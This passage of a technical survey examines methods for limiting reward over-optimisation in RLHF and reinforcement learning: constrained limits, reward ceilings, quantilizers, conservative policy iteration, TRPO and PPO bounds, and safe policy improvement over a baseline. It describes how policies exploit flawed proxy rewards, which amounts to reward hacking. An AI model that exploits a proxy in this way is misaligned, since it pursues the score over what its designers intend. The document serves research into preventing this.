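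During the constrained training, the algorithm keeps adjusting each component's weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier. When a component's average score goes over its limit, the weight falls until raising that score further no longer increases the policy's reward. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between the components significantly affects where the proxy points lie, so designers can't safely set the limits one component at a time. They also propose a method that searches for the points during a single run, which avoids the extra training but still needs some independent measure of quality.

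A limit that is too high allows over-optimisation, and one that is too low gives up real improvement. Even a limit at the right score may not hold the policy at the right place. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the constrained method with a gold model of 8 billion parameters and proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion. The method kept the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. They also report that its adjustable weights made training unstable, though this might partly reflect how they tuned it, since they were comparing it with a method of their own. The drift in gold reward is harder to explain by tuning.

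Another of their measurements suggests why the score is not enough. They compared responses produced during training with responses from the original model, and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same one higher. When the reward model's training data supported every token, or piece of text, in a response, the two models agreed in 75.9 per cent of comparisons. When the data did not support at least one token, they agreed in only 58.1 per cent. A policy can therefore stay at its threshold while producing more responses that the proxy scores inaccurately.

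### Reward ceilings

Designers can also change the reward itself so that very high scores bring little extra benefit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare the policy's response to a prompt with a response from the reference policy. If the reward model gives these responses the scores r and r_ref, the policy receives

training reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))).

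This is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would prefer the policy's response. A response that ties with the reference gets 0.5. Moving one point ahead adds 0.23, but moving from four points ahead to five adds only about 0.01. The policy therefore gets most of the available reward for clearly beating the reference, much as it would under an improvement rule. But the policy is compared with the original model throughout training, and the method doesn't test whether the policy is truly better.

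Fu and colleagues trained a model of 2 billion parameters with PPO and had another language model compare its responses with those of the original. On one benchmark, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate was 0.1 per cent with the raw reward and 70.8 per cent with the ceiling. Limiting the raw reward to a fixed maximum also helped. But clipping it to a band around its running average gave a win rate of zero, perhaps because the band rises with the policy's scores, so the incentive to raise them never ends.

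Designers need to know less in advance to set the ceiling than to set a proxy point. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, and designers don't need a gold evaluator to place the curve. But they have to trust the reward model's scale, which determines where the curve flattens. When Fu and colleagues moved a steeper version of the curve three points to the right, the policy learned slowly at first and exploited the reward later.

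Even the standard curve may flatten too late. The reward model's predicted preference followed the judge's win rate up to about 0.8 (a lead of 1.4 points) and became less reliable above that. The policy can still gain up to 0.2 more reward above this level, so the ceiling slows optimisation without stopping it. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter model and a different algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 without the ceiling, and it still fell with the ceiling, to about 0.62. This algorithm divides rewards by their spread within a group of responses, which may magnify the small differences that the ceiling leaves.

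Fu and colleagues found that the ceiling had little effect on the quality of the best policy reached during training. It mainly kept quality high for longer, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped. The point where the training reward levelled off then served as a practical signal to stop. The ceiling brought little benefit on a fourth model, which showed no clear over-optimisation.

### Quantilizers

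Jessica Taylor's quantilizers limit how much more likely any action can become, whatever its score. They are an early proposal for mild optimisation, which means pursuing a goal without maximising it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, illustrates the problem with maximising through the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard to whether it causes a crash.

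A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution p over actions, such as the strategies human traders use. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction f (often written q) of the probability, and draws one of them in proportion to its original probability. With f = 0.01, it samples from the top 1 per cent of p.

Every action that the quantilizer keeps becomes 1/f times as likely as before, and every other action gets a probability of zero. No action a can therefore have a probability above p(a)/f. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the amount by which the proxy overrates it, and assume that c is never negative. Then

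expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ Σ [p(a)/f] c(a) = (1/f) × expected cost under p.

If the human strategies would cause a crash once in a million times, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if the worst strategies have the highest proxy reward. If designers know only the average harm under p, they can guarantee the bound only with a policy that makes no action more than 1/f times as likely as under p, because all the harm could come from a single action. The quantilizer has the highest proxy reward of any such policy.

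A limit on each action's probability is much stricter than a limit on KL divergence. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward, a KL divergence of only 0.15 was enough to turn a one-in-a-billion exploit into a one-in-100 event. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 has a much larger KL divergence of 4.6, but it could produce the same exploit at most once in 10 million actions.

Low cost alone doesn't guarantee improvement. If C is the expected cost under p, the proxy gain can overstate the true gain by at most C(1/f − 1), so this is the improvement margin. Suppose that proxy rewards under p follow a standard normal distribution and that C is 0.01. Picking from the top 10 per cent then guarantees a true gain of about 1.7, and picking from the top 3 per cent guarantees about 1.9. The guarantee falls to about 1.7 for the top 1 per cent and below zero for the top 0.1 per cent. If the designers chose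 3 per cent but C was actually 0.1, they would have no guarantee of any gain.

Designers therefore need to know the average cost of the trusted behaviour in advance. This is hard to estimate if most of the cost comes from rare disasters, because even a long record of the behaviour may contain none. If f is too small, the quantilizer approaches a maximiser, and if f is close to one, it does little more than imitate the trusted behaviour.

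Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An action can win only if it is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n × p(a), so the expected harm is at most n times the expected harm under p. Gao and colleagues used 60,000 samples, and with that many the bound is nearly useless unless the expected harm under p is tiny. Designers can build an approximate quantilizer by drawing many responses and choosing at random among the best. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer without this sampling is harder, and a participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls it an open problem.

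The bound also weakens when a system quantilizes repeatedly. If it quantilizes separately at each of ten decisions with f = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over plans. Repeated training also weakens the bound, because keeping the top tenth of a policy's behaviour and then the top tenth of what remains is the same as keeping the top hundredth at once. Treating each new policy as trusted therefore adds no safety unless someone measures again how much harm it does.

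## Conservative policy iteration and its descendants

Conservative policy iteration also starts each update from the latest policy, but it estimates the expected gain first and stops when the gain is too small to trust. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) introduced it for problems in which the reward is correct but the estimates of long-run value are not. PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF, descends from it.

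### The algorithm

The advantage of an action in a given state is the change in return from taking that action once, instead of acting as the current policy p would, and then following p as before. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in every state. If the estimates are exact, switching to the greedy policy never lowers the return. If the state values behind them are wrong by up to x, the switch can lower the return by as much as

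2γx/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the step before. Kakade and Langford scale returns to the same range as rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and x = 0.01, the loss could be 0.18. With γ = 0.99 the formula gives almost 2, which is more than the whole range, so it offers no protection at all.

Their algorithm makes a partial switch instead, and only after a test:

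1. Propose a greedy policy g. Its policy advantage A is the average advantage of its actions over the states that p visits. The proposal must come within ε of the highest policy advantage available.
2. Estimate A from fresh runs, using enough of them to make the estimate  accurate to within ε/3.
3. If  is below 2ε/3, stop and keep p.
4. Otherwise, replace p with a mixture that follows g with probability α and p with probability 1 − α at each step, where α = (1 − γ)(Â − ε/3)/(4R) and R is the largest possible reward. Then go back to the first step.

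The threshold of 2ε/3 is twice the largest possible estimation error, so any accepted proposal has a true policy advantage of at least ε/3. Each update therefore raises the return by at least a fixed amount, and because the return cannot exceed R, the search has to end. Kakade and Langford prove that, with high probability, every update improves the policy and the algorithm uses at most 72R²/ε² proposals. When it stops, no policy has a policy advantage of 2ε or more over the one it returns.

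The value model that generates the proposals is accurate enough if its error in estimating advantages, taken for the worst action in each state, averages less than ε/2 over the states that p visits. The full greedy switch depends on the largest error in any state. Bad estimates in a few states that p hardly ever visits can therefore ruin the full switch but leave the partial switch valid.

### Why the step has to be small

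The policy advantage describes how g's actions would do in the states that p visits. The mixture takes one of g's actions with probability α at each step, so if it kept visiting the same states as p, its gain would be proportional to α. But once it has taken an action from g, it may end up in states where g is worse than p. The probability that this has happened before step t is

1 − (1 − α)^t,

or about tα when α is small. A loss of this kind requires an earlier action from g to change the state and another action from g to do badly there. Its probability is therefore proportional to α × α. In simplified form, Kakade and Langford's bound is

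gain in return ≥ αA/(1 − γ) − 2Rα²/(1 − γ)².

The right-hand side is largest at α = (1 − γ)A/(4R), where the guaranteed gain is A²/(8R). The algorithm uses this weight, with the conservative estimate Â − ε/3 in place of A.

Suppose that R = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.06. The estimate of the policy advantage is then accurate to within 0.02, and the algorithm stops if the estimate falls below 0.04. If the estimate is 0.42, the policy advantage is at least 0.40, and the algorithm gives g a weight of 1 per cent. The first term of the bound is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.02, so the return rises by at least 0.02. Doubling the weight to 2 per cent doubles the first term to 0.08 but quadruples the penalty, also to 0.08, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. Halving the weight keeps three-quarters of the guaranteed gain. As with early stopping on the curves of Gao and colleagues, falling short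 of the best point loses much less than overshooting it by the same factor.

The same example shows that improvement requires much less than optimality. Every update improves the policy, but the bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the optimum is too loose to be useful. Kakade and Langford's bound is 2ε/(1 − γ) multiplied by a mismatch ratio, which measures how much more often an optimal policy visits some state than the final policy does. The ratio is at least 1, so the bound is at least 1.2 here, although no return can exceed 1.

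Even when the reward is right, the algorithm guarantees improvement only as measured from a restart distribution, a spread of starting states that the designers choose, and not from the states where the system will actually start. Kakade and Langford use a restart distribution because ordinary runs may never reach the states where improvement is possible. In one of their examples, 50 states form a line with the goal at one end, and two of the three actions lead away from it. A policy that acts at random takes about 10^15 steps to reach the goal, so its ordinary runs would give no evidence that any action is better than another. Spreading out the starting states solves this problem, but Kakade and Langford note that an update cannot in general improve the return from both the restart distribution and the actual starting distribution at once.

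### From a mixture to a trust region

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks because each update adds another network. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) extended the bound to any new policy q by replacing α with the total variation distance between p and q in the state where it is largest. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the largest distance is at most α, the two policies can be run side by side so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. The earlier argument about the chance of having deviated then applies.

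Replacing total variation with KL divergence gives

return of q ≥ L(q) − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4γM/(1 − γ)².

Here L(q) is the return that q would have if it visited the same states as p, M is the largest absolute advantage of any action, and returns are no longer scaled down to the range of rewards. The two sides are equal when q = p, so any policy that raises the right-hand side above its value there is better than p under the given reward. This is the improvement-margin rule, with C times the divergence as its margin.

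The margin is very large. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, C is 39,600. An update with a KL divergence of 0.01 in some state would need a predicted gain of 396, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 100. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the steps would be very small with this C, and their practical algorithm departs from the theorem in three ways. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on KL divergence, averages the divergence over visited states instead of taking the maximum, and estimates the advantages from samples instead of using exact values.

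*Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes the first change as absorbing the unknown C into the learning rate. The change also loosens the requirement for improvement. Under the penalty, a policy that moves further from p needs a larger predicted gain, whereas under the limit any predicted gain is enough as long as the policy stays inside the permitted region. Averaging the divergence weakens the restraint further, because q can change drastically in states that p rarely visits, which contribute little to the average.

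*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later derived the weaker guarantee that remains, a worst-case limit on how much an update can lower the return, which depends on the size of the permitted region. TRPO therefore doesn't guarantee improvement, but it tended to improve steadily with little tuning in Schulman and colleagues' experiments on Atari games and simulated swimming, hopping and walking. Limiting the average divergence also worked about as well there as the stricter limit on the largest divergence.

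PPO drops the explicit limit too. For each sampled action, it takes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Raising the ratio above 1.2 doesn't increase the objective if the action's advantage is positive, and neither does lowering it below 0.8 if the advantage is negative. This removes the incentive for a large change but doesn't prevent one. If the ratio still passes these thresholds, for example because the network shares parameters across many situations, the clipped term for that action does nothing to bring it back. The clipped objective is a lower bound on the predicted gain but not on the return, because it includes no penalty for the change in visited states.

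The restraint still matters a great deal in practice. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trained policies on seven simulated robotics tasks, three times each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping the probability ratio at 0.8 and 1.2 scored 0.82 on average. A narrower range scored 0.76 and a wider one 0.70, and KL penalties of various strengths scored between 0.62 and 0.74. With no restraint the average was −0.39, mainly because one task ended far below the random policy. These scores use the same reward as training, so they show that restraint prevents bad updates, but not whether it prevents reward hacking.

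Work on language models still starts from the 2015 bound. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to motivate limits on the distance between the policy that generated the training data and the policy being trained. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies it to training on problems with checkable answers. Like TRPO, its algorithm replaces the largest divergence with an average, here over a batch of prompts, and so loses the formal guarantee.

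### The distance between theory and practice

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* reports that, at a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteed improvement requires the total variation between successive policies to stay below 0.25% in every state. Kakade and Langford's formula for α gives the same figure. The policy advantage cannot exceed R, so α cannot exceed (1 − γ)/4, which is 0.0025.

Practical algorithms change the policy much faster. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) measured the average KL divergence between successive policies in training runs of TRPO and PPO. According to *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, both algorithms kept it at around 0.05, at least 20 times too large to guarantee improvement. The factor of 20 seems to come from dividing 0.05 by 0.0025, which would compare a KL divergence with a limit on total variation distance. If so, it probably understates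 the gap, because for two normal distributions of equal width, a KL divergence of 0.05 corresponds to a total variation of about 0.13, or 50 times the limit. Another algorithm, Muesli, favours updates with a total variation of up to 0.46.

The success of these algorithms is consistent with the theorem. Kakade and Langford report that a two-state example can make their full bound exact for every α, so no bound that uses only the same quantities could be tighter. Ordinary tasks are presumably far from this worst case. The evidence for improvement under PPO therefore comes from experiments on particular tasks, and a designer who moves to a new task cannot rely on the theorem.

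### Attempts to avoid the small step

The step has to be small because the value estimates are reliable only in states that the current policy visits. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* proposes collecting data in states that the next policy will visit. The algorithm keeps a target policy fixed while a second policy gathers data and moves gradually towards the target policy's likely successor. Once the value estimates have stopped changing much, the target policy moves to its successor in one step. A version built on PPO matched or outperformed existing methods on Atari games and simulated robots, with much larger updates to the target policy. However, stable value estimates are not always accurate, though stability is a sign of accuracy, because an estimate can also settle on a wrong value. The formal guarantee assumes a limit on the value error, which training a neural network does not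 ensure.

Conservative policy iteration can also converge faster if some updates are allowed to make the policy worse. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, show that it is a form of the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard optimisation procedure from 1956. When α maximises the guaranteed gain of each update, coming ten times closer to the best available policy can take 100 times as many updates. If α instead shrinks roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of the update, it takes only about ten times as many. The faster schedule doesn't depend on the measured advantage, so its early steps can be far larger than the safe size and can make the policy worse. Its guarantee covers only the final policy, and holds only if the set of policies is shaped so that, roughly, any policy well short of the best leaves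 room for a noticeable first-order gain. A designer who may have to deploy an intermediate policy would have reason to prefer the slower schedule.

One variant of conservative policy iteration avoids storing a growing mixture of policies by fitting a single new policy to the mixture after each update. It therefore needs to keep at most two policies in memory, but the extra approximation weakens the theoretical rate of progress.

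Conservative updates also treat all actions alike, even when some estimates are much better than others. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, make the size of the change depend on the uncertainty about each action. The new probability of an action is proportional to

old probability × exp[estimated advantage × τ²/((τ² + σ²)β)],

where σ² is the variance of the error in the estimate, τ² is the variance of advantages that the designers expect beforehand, and β sets the general strength of the restraint. With τ² = β = 1, an action with an estimated advantage of 1 has its weight multiplied by 2.7 if the estimate is exact, but only by 1.3 if σ² is 3. An action with a negative estimate loses less weight when the estimate is uncertain. Doubt therefore keeps the policy near its current behaviour in both directions. Ordinary pessimism, which subtracts an allowance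 for uncertainty from every estimate, can instead turn a promising but uncertain action into one to avoid.

Oren and colleagues tested the rule on 20 small grid environments, adding random errors to exact values. It outperformed full greedy updates, pessimistic updates and a variant of conservative policy iteration, though the errors were of the kind the rule assumes. In Go on a 9 × 9 board, where the program had to estimate its own uncertainty, the rule raised playing strength by about 108 Elo points, or by 277 (winning roughly five games in six) with an additional value estimate for each action. The rule is optimal only for the simplified decision problem from which they derive it, and it has no threshold below which it leaves the policy unchanged.

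### Value estimates that err on the low side

In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) observe that the theory behind TRPO and PPO requires accurate values for essentially every state and action, which a value model with limited capacity cannot provide even with unlimited data. Their method, reliable policy iteration, restores a guarantee while requiring only that the model never overestimate values.

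It does so by requiring that the estimate for each state and action not exceed the immediate reward plus γ times the expected estimate for the next step. Suppose that a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.9, so its true value is 10. A constant estimate of 8 satisfies this requirement, because 1 + 0.9 × 8 is 8.2, but an estimate of 12 does not, because 1 + 0.9 × 12 is 11.8. Any set of estimates that satisfies the requirement everywhere lies at or below the true values. The method selects the set furthest from the previous estimates among those that satisfy the requirement and are nowhere lower than before, which raises the lower bound as far as the model allows.

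Reliable policy iteration then switches fully to the greedy policy. The conservative version mixes in the greedy policy with a weight derived from a new bound, which is again quadratic in α but includes the model's approximation error. In both versions, the lower bound on the policy's value never falls, but the true return can. For example, if the current policy has a true return of 10 and a certified lower bound of 8, the next policy's true return might be only 9. Eshwar and colleagues point out that a guarantee relative to the current policy's true return would require knowing that return, and the value model provides only an underestimate. Their guarantee therefore uses a weaker benchmark that can be checked.

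In an inventory problem with 50 stock levels, conservative policy iteration produced value estimates close to the true returns but worse policies than the reliable method. It learned very slowly on a chain of 50 states with only two rewards. The reliable method had the best average results on both problems, and its conservative version was competitive but varied more between runs on the inventory problem. Both tests used known models of the environment. On five simulated robotics tasks without such a model, a neural network version that enforces the inequality only approximately matched or beat a standard algorithm, with five runs per task. Its value estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns.

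The method can also get stuck if the value model cannot represent any higher estimate that still satisfies the inequality. The lower bound then stops rising even though better policies exist. Eshwar and colleagues do not regard this as a flaw, because it prevents harmful updates. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule involves the same trade-off.

### Steady improvement of the wrong reward

All of these guarantees assume the reward is correct. They cover errors in the value estimates, changes in which states the policy visits, or both. If the reward is a flawed proxy, they ensure steady improvement in the proxy, but the true return can fall at every step.

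The single-choice example from Karwowski and colleagues' geometry included an option B with a true reward of 3 and a proxy reward of 2, and an option C with those numbers reversed. Suppose the current policy always chooses B. The proxy gives C an advantage of 1. Because there is only one decision, γ is zero, and Kakade and Langford's formula gives C a weight of one-twelfth. The update raises the average proxy reward from 2 to about 2.08, as the theorem guarantees, but lowers the average true reward from 3 to about 2.92. Later updates continue in the same direction until the remaining proxy advantage falls below the threshold, when the policy chooses C nearly all the time.

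Smaller steps do not help. The loss from visiting new states shrinks with the square of α, so a small enough step makes it negligible compared with the gain. Reward errors behave differently. Let A be the policy advantage under the proxy, and let A_e be the policy advantage computed with the reward's error, proxy minus true reward, in place of the reward. For a small step,

true gain ≈ α(A − A_e)/(1 − γ).

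Halving the step size halves both the proxy gain and the part of that gain that comes from reward error. If the error's contribution A_e is larger than the proxy advantage A, even the smallest step lowers the true return.

The penalty for visiting new states may not apply to language models. If a whole response counts as one action, it has no effect on which prompt comes next, so the discount factor γ can be set to zero. The penalties in Kakade and Langford's bound and in the TRPO bound are then both zero, and the theorems would allow the policy to switch immediately to the response with the highest reward. The theory of conservative policy iteration therefore gives no reason for restraint in the setting of Gao and colleagues' experiments, where over-optimisation is best documented.

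Small steps give designers time to check what a policy does as it changes. If the total variation stays below 0.25% per update, a policy needs at least 400 updates to replace its behaviour in any situation completely. The test could also account for the reward's errors if the designers had an upper limit E on A_e. They would subtract both E and ε/3 from the estimated policy advantage, stop if too little remained, and otherwise use the remainder to choose α. The proof would then apply to the true return. Finding E requires independent judgements of how g's actions would turn out in the states that p visits.

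## Guaranteed improvement over a baseline

Designers who cannot put a single limit on the reward's error may still be able to describe the set of rewards that the evidence leaves open. They can then compare each candidate with an existing policy, the baseline b, under every reward in the set, and choose the candidate whose smallest gain is largest. The chosen policy q maximises

worst-case gain = min over plausible r of [J_r(q) − J_r(b)],

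where J_r is the return under reward r. If the uncertainty concerns the environment, models of the environment take the place of rewards. The baseline gains exactly zero in every case, so the best score is never negative and keeping the baseline is always allowed. If the true reward is in the set, the true gain is at least as large as the worst-case gain.

### Three ways to choose

Suppose that two rewards are plausible and that the designers have three alternatives to the baseline:

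| Option | Return under first reward | Return under second reward | Average | Worst case | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 11 | 2 | 6.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Z | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | −6 |

Y has the highest average, but it is worse than the baseline if the second reward is the true one. Z has the best worst case, never earning less than 3, but it gives up 6 points if the first reward is true. Only X beats the baseline under both rewards, so it has the highest worst-case gain. Choosing at random between Y and Z would not do better, since the best such mixture guarantees a gain of only about 0.74. However, X earns 9 points less than Y if the first reward is true.

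The worst-case return also depends on constants added to a reward's returns, which should not matter. If we add 100 to every return under the second reward, the option with the best worst case changes from Z to Y, although the comparisons between options and the gains stay the same.

### Robust baseline regret

Petrik and colleagues proposed this criterion for uncertain environments under the name minimising robust baseline regret. They wanted a policy that departs from the baseline where the model is accurate and follows the baseline elsewhere. In one of their examples, a candidate policy earns 1 point more than the baseline in a well-understood state, then takes the same action as the baseline in a state where the outcome is either +10 or −10. The candidate earns 11 or −9 in total, and the baseline earns 10 or −10. The candidate therefore gains 1 point over the baseline in both cases, even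 though its worst return is far below the baseline's best.

The best policy may have to be random. In the opening section's two-action example, each action gains 1 in one possible world and nothing in the other, so only a random choice between them guarantees a gain. The solution is also never further from the optimum than the baseline is, and it comes close to the optimum if the model is accurate in the states that the baseline and an optimal policy visit.

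Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in its size. Even finding the worst world for a fixed candidate is hard. If we were evaluating a single policy, we could find its worst world easily by picking the most harmful response to each action separately. But when we compare the candidate with the baseline, the worst world must be bad for the candidate and good for the baseline. If both policies pass through the same state, a response that hurts the candidate there may also hurt the baseline, so we can no longer choose each response separately. The proof shows that a fast way of finding the worst world would also let us decide quickly whether a logical formula can be made true, which is a standard hard problem.

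The difficulty disappears if the designers know exactly how the environment responds to the baseline's actions. The baseline's return is then the same in every possible world, so maximising the worst-case return also maximises the worst-case gain. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm assumes this even when it is only roughly true, because the data usually come from running the baseline. In a simulation of trading energy with a battery, the algorithm gave the best results in most cases. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that if the baseline might take any action in any state, the algorithm would treat the whole model as exact and offer no more protection than ordinary learning.

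### High-confidence tests on recorded data

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) avoids the search through possible worlds by testing one candidate policy on recorded data. The user sets a floor for performance, such as the baseline's known return, and the acceptable probability δ of adopting a policy below it. Like the procedure of Sawarni and colleagues, the algorithm selects a candidate on one part of the data, here a fifth of the recorded runs, and tests it on the rest. It outputs the candidate if the lower confidence bound on the candidate's return reaches the floor, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

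The recorded runs come from older policies, so the algorithm has to reweight them. It multiplies the return of each run by

[q(a₁|s₁)/p(a₁|s₁)] × [q(a₂|s₂)/p(a₂|s₂)] × … ,

where p is the policy that produced the run and q(a|s) is the probability that the candidate takes action a in state s. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return, provided that p sometimes does whatever q would do. But it can vary enormously. If the candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to take each of the 20 actions in a run, that run gets a weight of about a million. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the data needed by methods of this kind grow exponentially with the length of a run.

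Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the lower bound. The strictest makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of weighted returns. In 100,000 trials on skewed data with a permitted error rate of 5 per cent, it made no errors, so it must also reject many good policies. A bootstrap method, which repeatedly resamples the data, had an error rate close to 5 per cent but can exceed that limit for some distributions. Both methods need more data than ordinary learning, but conservative policy iteration would have needed more runs than Thomas and colleagues plotted to make a single safe change in their small grid environment.

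Repeating the test weakens the guarantee. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound on the probability of accepting a policy below the floor at least once in k rounds from 2δ to kδ. With δ at 5 per cent, the bound reaches 50 per cent after ten rounds and a useless 100 per cent after twenty, though Thomas notes that it may not be tight. The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same, but companies that choose advertisements for individual users often retrain their policies every day because their environment changes.

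### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

A test of this kind accepts or rejects a whole policy. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method by Laroche and colleagues, instead restricts the policy action by action. It counts how often a fixed data set contains each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.

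Suppose the baseline takes actions A, B and C in some state with probabilities of 60, 35 and 5 per cent, and only C falls below the threshold. The new policy keeps C at 5 per cent, even if its few recorded results look excellent, and gives the other 95 per cent to A or B, whichever looks better.

With S states, A actions and a largest possible return of V in absolute size, SPIBB guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

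true gain ≥ estimated gain − [4V/(1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × log(2 × S × A × 2^S/δ)].

The threshold N controls the last term, which is an improvement margin. Raising N shrinks the margin, but the policy must then copy the baseline more often, which limits the estimated gain. If no count reaches N, the new policy is the baseline. SPIBB needs good samples only where it changes the policy, whereas an earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues needs every action to be well sampled in every state. In Laroche and colleagues' experiments, the earlier theorem gave only a trivial bound.

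Even this margin is far too large to use in practice. Laroche and colleagues' main test was a grid with 25 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, where the baseline earned 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. With N = 20 and δ = 5 per cent, the margin is about 128, although no return in the grid could exceed 1. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges the formula to give the threshold N for a desired margin. For a margin of 0.1 in this grid, N would have to be about 33 million observations. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds therefore comes from experiments.

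Those experiments are fairly convincing for small environments. Laroche and colleagues repeated each one 100,000 times with fresh data and examined the worst 1 per cent of the resulting policies. In the grid, ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large data sets, because some actions appeared only once or twice and their estimates happened to look good. SPIBB avoided these disasters, with only slight losses when N was low and the data contained just ten runs.

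"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" also tests a neural network version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter. Exact repetitions are rare when positions and speeds vary continuously, so this version counts similar situations instead. Ordinary learning produced policies that did worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB beat the baseline on average at every threshold from 1 upwards, and in the worst tenth of runs once the threshold reached 8.

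A variant of SPIBB lets the policy take rarely observed actions less often than the baseline, but never more often. The safety proof no longer applies, but in the experiments the variant was usually safer and better than the original. This seems to be because actions that a sensible baseline seldom takes tend to be poor. The advantage disappeared when the data came from a policy that acted at random.

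Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with an error budget ε for each state:

Σ e(s, a) × |q(a|s) − b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over actions and e(s, a), the bound on the estimation error, shrinks as one over the square root of the count. An action with 100 times as many observations can therefore change ten times as much at the same cost. This rule beat SPIBB in their experiments. Its theoretical guarantee is weaker, since it needs an additional assumption and its margin grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), where SPIBB's grows in proportion to it.

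TRPO and PPO also limit changes to the policy, but their limits do not depend on how much evidence supports each change. Nadjahi and colleagues also point out that when these methods are used on a fixed data set, limiting each update only relative to the previous policy eventually leads to the same policy as having no limit. A designer would therefore have to keep the baseline fixed until new data arrive.

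All these versions of SPIBB need the baseline's probability of taking each action in each state. If the baseline is the practice of doctors or farmers, perhaps nobody has written these probabilities down. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the recorded runs and prove that the guarantee still holds with an extra error term, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of runs.

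### When the reward is uncertain

SPIBB's margin covers sampling error in the rewards, but not the possibility that the recorded reward differs from what the designers want. Covering that possibility requires a plausible set that includes reward functions other than the recorded one, and the designers need evidence to decide which ones belong in it.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, use an expert's behaviour to narrow down the possible rewards. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known state features and that the expert's return is within ε of the best possible. Every set of weights under which the expert does that well remains plausible, and their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return across these sets. It can find this policy in polynomial time if an ordinary learning algorithm can solve the problem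 for each fixed reward.

Huang and colleagues maximise the worst-case return instead of the worst-case gain over the expert. In their example, the expert takes a route worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while a second route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25 both rewards are plausible, and their method takes the second route because it never earns less than 90. The worst-case gain criterion would keep the expert's route, since the second route loses 10 points under the first reward. Their choice is reasonable because they want policies for new environments, where the expert's old behaviour may be impossible or pointless and so cannot serve as a baseline. The possible loss of 10 points matters more when the baseline is a working policy that people already rely on.

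Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalise the problem to other kinds of feedback. For instance, if someone prefers one run to another, the only rewards that remain plausible are those that give the preferred run at least as high a return. More feedback can shrink this set of rewards but not enlarge it. They choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the plausible rewards, where the loss depends on the application.

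For planning, their loss is the shortfall from the best policy under each reward. Minimizing the worst-case shortfall can lead to a different choice than comparing policies with a baseline. In the four-option example, Y has the smallest worst-case shortfall, at 3 points compared with 9 for X, but Y is worse than the baseline under the second reward. A designer who wants a nearly optimal policy whatever the true reward is may therefore have to accept one that could be worse than the baseline.

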